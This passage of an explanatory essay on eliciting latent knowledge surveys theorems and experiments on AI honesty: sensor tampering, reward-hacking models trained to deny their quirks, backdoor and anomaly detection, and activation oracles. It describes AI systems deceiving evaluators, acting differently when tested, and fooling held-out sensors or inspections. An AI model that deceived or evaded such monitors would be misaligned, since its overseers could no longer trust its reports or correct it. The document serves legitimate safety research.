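To cheat this way, the reporter has to identify which features people misjudge, and running a huge predictor many times to do so might take more computation than translating honestly. Christiano and colleagues reply that a model only slightly better than the human one might reveal the same misjudgements with little computation. They say their general argument that such checks can be cheated is far from conclusive, and think some other consistency check might make honesty the easier policy.

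### What the 2026 theorems rule out

Friedl and colleagues turn this problem into mathematics. Let Y be the thing that somebody asks about and D the answer. They define two properties:

- An answer is *truthful* if D is the actual value of Y.
- An answer is *honest* if, according to the agent's own model of the world and given what it observes, no other value of Y is more probable than D.

An agent is truthful or honest only if it gives truthful or honest answers in every situation. An answer can be honest without being truthful. For example, a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time. If they wrongly report that a player is offside and the referee believes them, the referee's call is honest but not truthful.

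The theorems concern *robustly capable* agents, which choose the best available policy in every situation, including unfamiliar ones. By Theorem 4.1, if an agent's observations are enough to settle the answer, then above some level of capability its best guess is always correct, so the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones. Linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time don't meet this demanding condition. Where it holds, rewarding true answers also rewards honest ones.

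Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. If agents can learn to predict these mistakes, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and gives the answer the evaluator will believe. This happened with the ten replicas. Random mistakes don't necessarily have this effect, because the truth may still be the best guess at what the evaluator will say.

Theorem 5.2 is the impossibility result, and it applies even when the evaluator makes no mistakes in training. The proof compares two goals:

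1. One goal is to give the true answer. The other is to give the answer that the evaluator will think true.
2. During training the evaluator is always right, so both goals lead to the same answers.
3. An agent with the second goal therefore gets a perfect score in training.
4. In some situation outside training, the evaluator would be wrong. There the agent gives the wrong answer, even though its own model implies the right one.
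5. A training strategy that is indifferent between agents with perfect scores may produce this agent.

The argument depends mostly on its last step, where "indifferent" means that, for all the developers know, training could produce either agent. Friedl and colleagues summarise their result as showing that no strategy relying only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, which is slightly broader than what they prove. A learning algorithm that reliably favoured honest agents, because honesty was simpler or quicker to compute, wouldn't be indifferent, so the theorem wouldn't apply to it. The penalties on complexity and computing time are attempts to find such an algorithm.

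The theorem shows that correct feedback alone cannot guarantee an honest agent. It does not estimate how often training would produce the dishonest agent, which could be almost always or almost never. It also does not rule out strategies that examine the agent's internals, and Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from interpretability methods as future work. They assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so an ontology mismatch would be a further difficulty.

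### Reporters for language models

Researchers have since built something like a reporter for language models. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) adds a small set of weights that are switched on only after the model has answered. The model then reviews its own answer and ends the review with a pass or a fail. Because these weights are off while the model writes its answer, training them can't make the answers worse.

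The training data resembles the operator's labels in the vault. Another AI wrote the reviews, and it could compare the model's answers with and without instructions that encouraged bad behaviour. Dietz and colleagues also tried to keep only examples where the fault wasn't obvious from the instructions or the answer. A reviewer that merely simulated an outside reader should therefore have misjudged some of these examples.

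They tested the method on a Llama 3.3 model that other researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks in its reward and to deny doing so. For example, answers supposedly earned a higher reward if they gave countries' populations in brackets.

| Reviewer | Faulty answers caught | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, without the extra weights | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 | 46.1% | 98.3% |
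| The model with the extra weights | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The quirks were fictional, so ordinary Llama could only go by what looked odd. The reviewer did much better, and some of its reviews named the quirk, which suggests it was using something the model had learned. It did about as well when trained without any topics related to exploiting rewards. But Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once and reported the best of two to four ways of asking for the review. The training reviews also covered only faults that another AI could recognise, so the result doesn't show how the reviewer would answer about something no labeller understands.

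Two similar methods from 2025 train models to report honestly on their own behavior. OpenAI trained models to write a separate confession after each answer, and rewarded honesty in the confession independently of the answer. In Self-Report Fine-Tuning, researchers trained models to admit simple factual mistakes, and in tests the models also admitted to hidden aims.

Another approach is to collect labels from increasingly careful evaluators and mark each label with the evaluator's quality. Trainers would then ask the reporter to answer as a near-perfect evaluator would, one better than any that exists. The Alignment Research Center had considered this idea among the prize entries. It objected that the reporter might learn only how the existing labels came about, and behave badly when asked about a quality that no label in training could have had.

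Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried a small version of this in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. A language model had to judge whether a user's one-digit addition was correct. The reward for wrongly agreeing varied, and a label told the model how large it was. A model trained without labels accepted 47.9 per cent of wrong sums. When the model was trained with labels and then given the label for an evaluator who never rewards false agreement, it accepted 21.6 per cent on average. Only six of the nine training runs worked, and in the other three the model kept agreeing with users.

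The model had never seen that label, but it did not have to generalise far. Training had already rewarded honesty in part of the range, because correcting a wrong sum earned more than agreeing with it for every label below 100 per cent. People can also check one-digit sums, so the experiment is only weak evidence about facts that no evaluator can check.

### Whether plain questions are enough

Christiano and colleagues want answers only to *narrow* questions, meaning ones that people already understand and that have a definite answer. They think these might be enough to guide even a very powerful AI. Suppose the AI is comparing many plans. You ask plain questions about what each would do to you over the next 24 hours, and choose the future version of yourself whom you would most trust to decide. For example, you might prefer the one who had dinner to the one who missed it. That future self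 chooses the next one in the same way, and so on for many steps, until a much wiser one judges the plans. Nobody has to evaluate things that they can't yet understand.

The scheme assumes that keeping people safe and reasonably happy is easy enough for the AI to do alongside its other tasks. Small errors at each step could also add up to a bad result. Christiano and colleagues answer that people already run this risk because they rely on their future selves to make good decisions.

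Shimi doubts that plain questions are enough even for the diamond. *Is ELK enough?*, based on joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, describes a plan that permanently feeds all the sensors the data they would have received if nothing had happened. Once this starts, the real diamond no longer affects any observation. An efficient predictor might stop tracking it and reuse its variable for the diamond in the fake data. A perfect direct translator would then answer "Yes, the diamond is in the vault" whether or not a thief had taken it.

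The owner could instead ask whether anything has tampered with the sensors. The predictor has to represent tampering, because its shortcut is safe only if the tampering is permanent. But suppose the plan is to build a second AI that is smarter than the predictor. The predictor can predict that the sensors will keep showing a diamond but not what the second AI will do, just as a weak chess player can predict losing to a champion but not the champion's moves. So it might never compute whether the second AI tampers with anything. The owner would have to ask whether the plan builds an AI that could tamper with the sensors, and other cases may require more questions.

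One commenter on the post imagines a system in which the part that chooses plans shares most of its calculation with the reporter, so that whatever the planner knew would be available to the reporter too. Shimi accepts that the examples probably don't apply to such a system, and that they are a problem mainly when nobody can question the planner. In the original vault, however, the planner may just search through possible actions and have no knowledge of its own to share.

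In practice, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters in different ways and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reported tampering. A human simulator should report tampering only where people would, so even one report would be worth investigating. This helps if at least one reporter is honest. In Shimi's first example, it wouldn't help an owner who asked only about the diamond, because all the reporters would rely on a predictor that had stopped tracking the diamond.

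## Extra sensors and signs of tampering inside the model

An owner who can't trust a reporter's answers can add checks that don't depend on them, or look for signs of a fake in the predictor's calculations.

Redundant sensors can make faking unprofitable even if each one is easy to fool. Suppose the owner installs seven cameras and pays only when all of them show the diamond. In the earlier comparison, replaying an old video on one camera cost the system 2 and convinced the owner 99 per cent of the time. If each camera needs its own replay, fooling all seven costs 14 and works about 93 per cent of the time. The observed payoff for faking then falls from 97 to about 79, slightly below the 80 for guarding the diamond.

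Extra cameras help only if the system has to fool each one separately. One glass replica would fool all seven, so the owner would do better to add a different kind of sensor, such as a weighing scale. Extra sensors can expose a fake that passes the sensors already installed, but not one that would pass every check the owner can afford.

Redundant sensors also help when tampering fails. If an AI fakes the picture from only one of two cameras, the pictures contradict each other, whereas if it honestly tries to guard the diamond but fails, both cameras show an empty pedestal.

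Christiano, writing for ARC in 2022, saw some promise in hardened sensors, which are very difficult to tamper with. He found it hard to imagine a rebellion in the modern world succeeding without leaving a trace. People could reject any plan whose records might be the result of tampering, so they wouldn't need proof from the sensors that all was well.

But he had two worries about relying on them. First, a "sensor reading" may just be whatever ends up in a dataset on some computer, so an AI that took control of that computer could erase the evidence, however good the cameras were. Second, he disliked the idea of a world where all the most capable AI systems in some sense "want" to tamper and only the defenders' physical advantage stops them. A mistaken assumption or an outside shock could end that advantage. Improving the sensors a little at a time might even produce systems that work well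 for years and then fail suddenly and catastrophically.

### Held-out sensors

A *held-out* sensor is one whose readings aren't used to train or score the system it checks. In *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, Wentworth proposes a predictor that forecasts every sensor and a planner that is scored on only some of them. With one scored camera and one held-out camera, a plan that fakes both scores no higher than a plan that fakes only the scored one. If faking the held-out camera takes any extra effort, a planner that fakes the scored camera will leave the held-out one alone. The owner can then compare the two predicted pictures, and a mismatch suggests tampering.

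The planner may still fool the held-out camera by accident. Commenters on the proposal point out that a screen in front of the pedestal would block both views. Such accidents become more likely as the owner scores more cameras, because making one good replica then takes less effort than faking each view separately. A held-out sensor should therefore measure something the scored sensors don't.

A thief, unlike the planner, has a reason to fool everybody. Wentworth suggests comparing the diamond with earlier pictures of it. If the stone has a tiny flaw that the thief doesn't know about, a fake will probably lack it. The comparison doesn't help if the thief can copy the stone exactly, or had put up a screen before the first picture was taken.

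The standing objection is that a capable model can predict the held-out sensors too. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* raises it against training a reporter on answers from people who can see extra sensors. A human simulator could learn to predict all the readings and then give the answers people would conclude from them. It might detect the sensors, or infer their likely locations from the owner's past behaviour. When in doubt, it could answer as if a sensor exists.

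The owner could also ask a predictor what an imaginary sensor would show, which would be much cheaper than installing one. But the predictor was trained only on sensors that existed. If it can infer that the imaginary sensor was never built, it may predict what would happen after someone typed in a false description, rather than what the sensor would have shown.

Held-out sensors also become less informative each time the owner uses them to reject a design and try another. Suppose the owner thinks it equally likely that faking is rare or common among the designs available:

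| | Fakes only the scored camera | Fakes both cameras | Guards the diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| If faking is rare | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| If faking is common | 80% | 15% | 5% |

If the first design passes the comparison, the chance that it fakes both cameras is 20 per cent. If three designs fail and the fourth passes, the chance is 71 per cent, because the failures suggest that faking is common. Wentworth agreed with a commenter that the check is good for one use. Another commenter thought it would stay useful for several rounds, though less so each time. That seems right as long as the owner keeps count of the failures.

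### Surprise inspections

An owner can also send an inspector without warning. If the inspector visits on one night in ten and always recognises an empty pedestal, the penalty needed to deter a replayed video rises from 17 to 170, but the inspections cost a tenth as much as nightly visits.

Surprise inspections work best when the system can't tell when they will happen. Volkswagen's software could recognise the official emissions test, and some AI models cheat less when told they are being tested. The inspector must also be able to return with an honest report, which an AI in control of the building might prevent.

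If the owner doesn't know what to look for, another AI could design the experiment, for example by explaining how to build an X-ray machine that shows the room is empty. But such an experiment could itself tamper with the vault and produce alarming evidence when nothing was wrong. ARC considers counting the steps needed to produce the evidence, on the theory that revealing an existing fake should take fewer steps than creating one.

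This test can fail for the most thorough fakes. Suppose a fake that took 10*N* + 100 steps to set up takes *N* steps to expose. A fake that took 200 steps to set up is exposed in 10, which looks suspicious. One that took 3,100 steps needs 300. The experiment could create a simple fake from scratch in an untouched vault in fewer steps than that, so the vault with the most tampering would look safer than the untouched one.

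### The normal reason for a picture

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* looks for a fake in how the predictor arrives at its forecast. Pictures of a safe diamond are coherent. They show the same stone from every angle and in every frame, because there is a stone in the room. Faked pictures are coherent because somebody designed them to look that way. ARC hopes that these two causes leave different traces in the predictor, and describes how a detector might use them:

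1. Collect cases in which the diamond appears safe and people are confident that it is.
2. Explain, from the predictor's internal workings, why it forecasts such coherent pictures in these cases. If it models light and matter, the explanation may be that light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms.
3. When the predictor forecasts a picture of the diamond for a new plan, work out how much of that forecast the explanation accounts for.
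4. Flag the plan if too much is left over.

Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture doesn't change, but the explanation no longer applies, because the atoms didn't stay where they were. This would be true even if the fake matched the diamond atom for atom, so in principle this method could catch a substitution that no physical test of the stone would reveal.

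The detector doesn't need to recognise the method of tampering. It shouldn't flag the trap that makes thieves vanish, because the picture still comes from light reflecting off the diamond. But it could raise a false alarm if a jeweller takes the diamond away for cleaning and puts it back, since the stone hasn't stayed in place even though the owner has lost nothing. A flag is therefore best treated as a reason to investigate.

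ARC also suggests a small test in the Game of Life. Two sensors each watch one cell, and the cells are 50 rows and 50 columns apart. In every training case where the second sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, a single moving pattern called a glider has travelled from one to the other. The detector should then flag a new case where the sensors give the same readings because two separate gliders happen to arrive 200 steps apart.

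Nobody has yet defined "explanation" precisely enough to build such a detector for a large model. It also may not always be possible to distinguish different mechanisms. In 2022 Christiano gave only about a 20 per cent chance to the general result that it is. If no efficient method can distinguish them, as in the Carmichael analogy, reading the predictor's internals won't help either. Mechanistic anomaly detection could therefore catch fakes that pass every check people can make from outside, but not a fake that no efficient algorithm can recognise.

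### ARC's programme in 2026

The Alignment Research Center now works mainly on how to find explanations in the first place. A researcher's 2026 overview of its work lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan that is "mostly on the back burner". According to the overview, nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, although some of the researcher's colleagues remain optimistic.

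ARC currently aims to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, instead of running it on many examples. This matters for failures so rare that test runs would probably miss them. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, the explanation behind such an estimate could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, so an algorithm would have to use it for them.

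ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* makes progress on the simplest case, with a method for estimating the average output of simple networks with random weights. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of ordinary sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It also gave usable probability estimates for some events far too rare for sampling to find. But it relies on the weights being random, and the vault's predictor would be a trained network.

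Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes the programme as two bets: that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, and that finding explanations for neural networks is feasible. He thinks the first is very likely true and the second less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He still expects explanations to help define training rewards in terms of what causes people's observations, but ARC has spent little time on this recently because it has to find the explanations first.

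One objection in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* is that a search for explanations has to cover a model's hidden scheming, even though the scheming doesn't affect its performance in training, without wasting effort on all the other details that don't affect it either. A 2026 reply from within ARC describes ARC's answers to such questions as much clearer than a year earlier.

### A benchmark with fake successes

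Fabien Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested simpler detectors in 2023. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* contains four datasets, including the short programs about a diamond. Each example comes with several measurements and a true answer that isn't used to train the detector. In the *trusted* examples, the measurements are always right. In some of the *untrusted* examples, every measurement is positive even though the desired outcome didn't happen.

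| Dataset | Question | Measurements | Trusted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is the diamond still in the program's list? | Shine, hardness and printed description | Programs built from simple actions |
| Generated stories | Will an AI in a story really make its target profit? | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a phone call and the transactions | Simply written stories with fewer complications |
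| Text properties | Does a text meet a certain condition? | Signs of three edits that should follow if it does | Texts without other edits that imitate those three |
| Function correctness | Is a program correct? | Five to ten test results | Programs of four lines or fewer |

Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements, including the misleading ones, then tried to turn it into a detector. For the simplest baselines, they trained a model on only the trusted examples, or on all the measurements as if they were correct.

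Several other methods used a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The most successful on most of the datasets was *probing for evidence of tampering*. The researchers trained this probe to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements disagreed, hoping it would also recognise tampering that succeeded. Another probe was meant to detect fakes by how much they differed from trusted successes. The researchers trained a third after removing information about the overall measurement result from the model's activity. *Exclusion fine-tuning* instead retrained the model, leaving out the overall result for untrusted examples where at least one measurement was negative.

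Each method's score, called AUROC, is how often it ranked a random real success above a random fake one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ceiling was the score of a model trained on the true answers. The table also shows how well the original model predicted individual measurements, on a similar scale.

| Dataset | Predicting a measurement | Detecting fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 0.97 | Four methods beat the baselines |
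| Generated stories | 0.92 | All three newer probes beat the baselines but stayed far below a nearly perfect ceiling |
| Text properties | 0.84 | Two probes beat the baselines but not by enough to approach the ceiling |
| Function correctness | 0.77 | No method clearly beat the baselines |

The paper's results section says that no method came close to the ceiling on the diamond dataset, but its summary of the datasets says that four did.

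The two datasets with the weakest results also lack cases where failed tampering leaves strong evidence, so they may be unfair tests of a method that relies on such evidence. But nobody trained a system to avoid the detectors, which probably made the task easier than it would be in practice. The successful fakes passed every measurement in a small set, but a person with enough time could usually have found the truth by reading the program or story. The benchmark therefore tests fakes near the lower end of the scale.

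Evidence of tampering is also ambiguous when thieves are attacking the vault. If the AI protects the camera from a thief, a slightly worse defence would have left signs of tampering, just as a slightly worse fake would have. A detector that looks for plans whose slightly worse versions would leave such signs might flag the successful defence too.

### Probes on models that give false answers

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether a probe could find a correct answer that a model doesn't give. They trained 96 models to answer correctly when the question included the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it included "Bob". In one dataset, models that saw "Bob" were trained to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

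They trained probes on Alice's questions and then used them on Bob's. A probe could fit the training data by tracking either the correct answer or whatever the model was about to output, just as the direct translator and the human simulator both fit theirs. In the models' middle layers, the probes mostly tracked the correct answer. The best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap in scores between untruthful and truthful contexts.

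The harder test trained probes only on Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones. The best method still recovered 75 per cent of the gap between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, for an average score of about 0.79. Two methods that learned from all the questions without using correct answers recovered only 15 and 36 per cent. A few reliable labels on easy cases may therefore help more than many unlabelled hard cases.

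Mallen and colleagues also built an anomaly detector from the probes' outputs on Alice's easy questions. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95, even though no false answers were used to build it. But every false answer came with the same name, which is a much more regular sign than a vault's owner could expect. The researchers had also trained the models on the correct answers, so they had good reason to think the models represented them. As with the detector that Wen and colleagues tried, success on deliberately flawed models may not carry over to faults that arise in ordinary training.

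### Nudging the weights

ARC proposed *backdoors* as a test for mechanistic anomaly detection. A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when a trigger appears, so researchers know which outputs have an abnormal cause. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, look for that cause by making many small changes to the model's weights. After each change, they record how well the model still fits a set of trusted examples and how strongly it still favours its original output on the input being checked. The two measures should rise and fall together if the same mechanism produces both that output and the model's behaviour on the trusted examples, so a low correlation suggests that a different mechanism produced the output.

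| Trigger in the language model | Best earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed marker in the prompt | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A biography showing that the user is a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A backdoor designed to be hard to see in the model's activity | 0.910 | 1.000 |

These scores are close to perfect, but they come from a model with about two billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Testing the fixed marker on an eight-billion-parameter model gave similar results. The method takes more compute than reading the model's activity once, and it needs examples where people trust the mechanism as well as the answer.

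When fakes are rare, most alarms may be false. Keenan and colleagues suggest that users could set the alarm to go off for 5 per cent of trusted examples. If the owner checks 1,000 plans and one is a fake, even a detector that catches every fake would raise about 50 false alarms. The researchers therefore suggest first running a detector that needs little compute, then using theirs to confirm its alarms.

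A swap in the vault may also be harder to detect than a backdoor. A predictor that simulates physics could use the same machinery for light from a real diamond and light from a replica. Changing its weights might then affect both forecasts in the same way, so the correlation would stay high. Detecting the swap would require explaining what the machinery calculated in each case, which is closer to what ARC originally wanted.

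### Activation oracles

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer ordinary questions about another model's *activations*, the numbers its internal units produce as it works. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) inserted these numbers into a copy of the model along with a question. They trained the copy on about a million examples of tasks such as identifying a text's sentiment or predicting the words around a passage. They then asked it about models with secrets, though its training had included no activations from such models.

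One test used the game Taboo, in which a model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) had introduced such a model to study hidden knowledge. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that examined the model's internals. In another test, a model followed coded instructions without revealing them, and the oracle identified the instructions 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent. On three of four tasks, the best oracles matched or beat every other method, including those that only questioned the model.

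Oracles could in principle reveal a fake that passes every outside check, if the model represents the fake and the oracle can put it into words. But they are still too inaccurate for anyone to rely on a single answer. In the Taboo test, the oracle was wrong almost four times out of five, and Karvonen and colleagues could tell only because they knew the secret word.

Researchers have begun to ask oracles about things that are harder to verify. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses one to ask whether a model believes it is being tested or is in real use. The researchers took activations from three depths in the model. They also asked the question with the two options in each order, because an oracle may be biased towards whichever option comes last.

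More training doesn't always make an oracle more reliable. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that an oracle trained further on activations from models with secrets can develop blind spots for particular concepts. An owner could look for blind spots by planting a known secret in a test model and asking the oracle about it, but this would reveal only blind spots for the kinds of secret the owner thought to plant.
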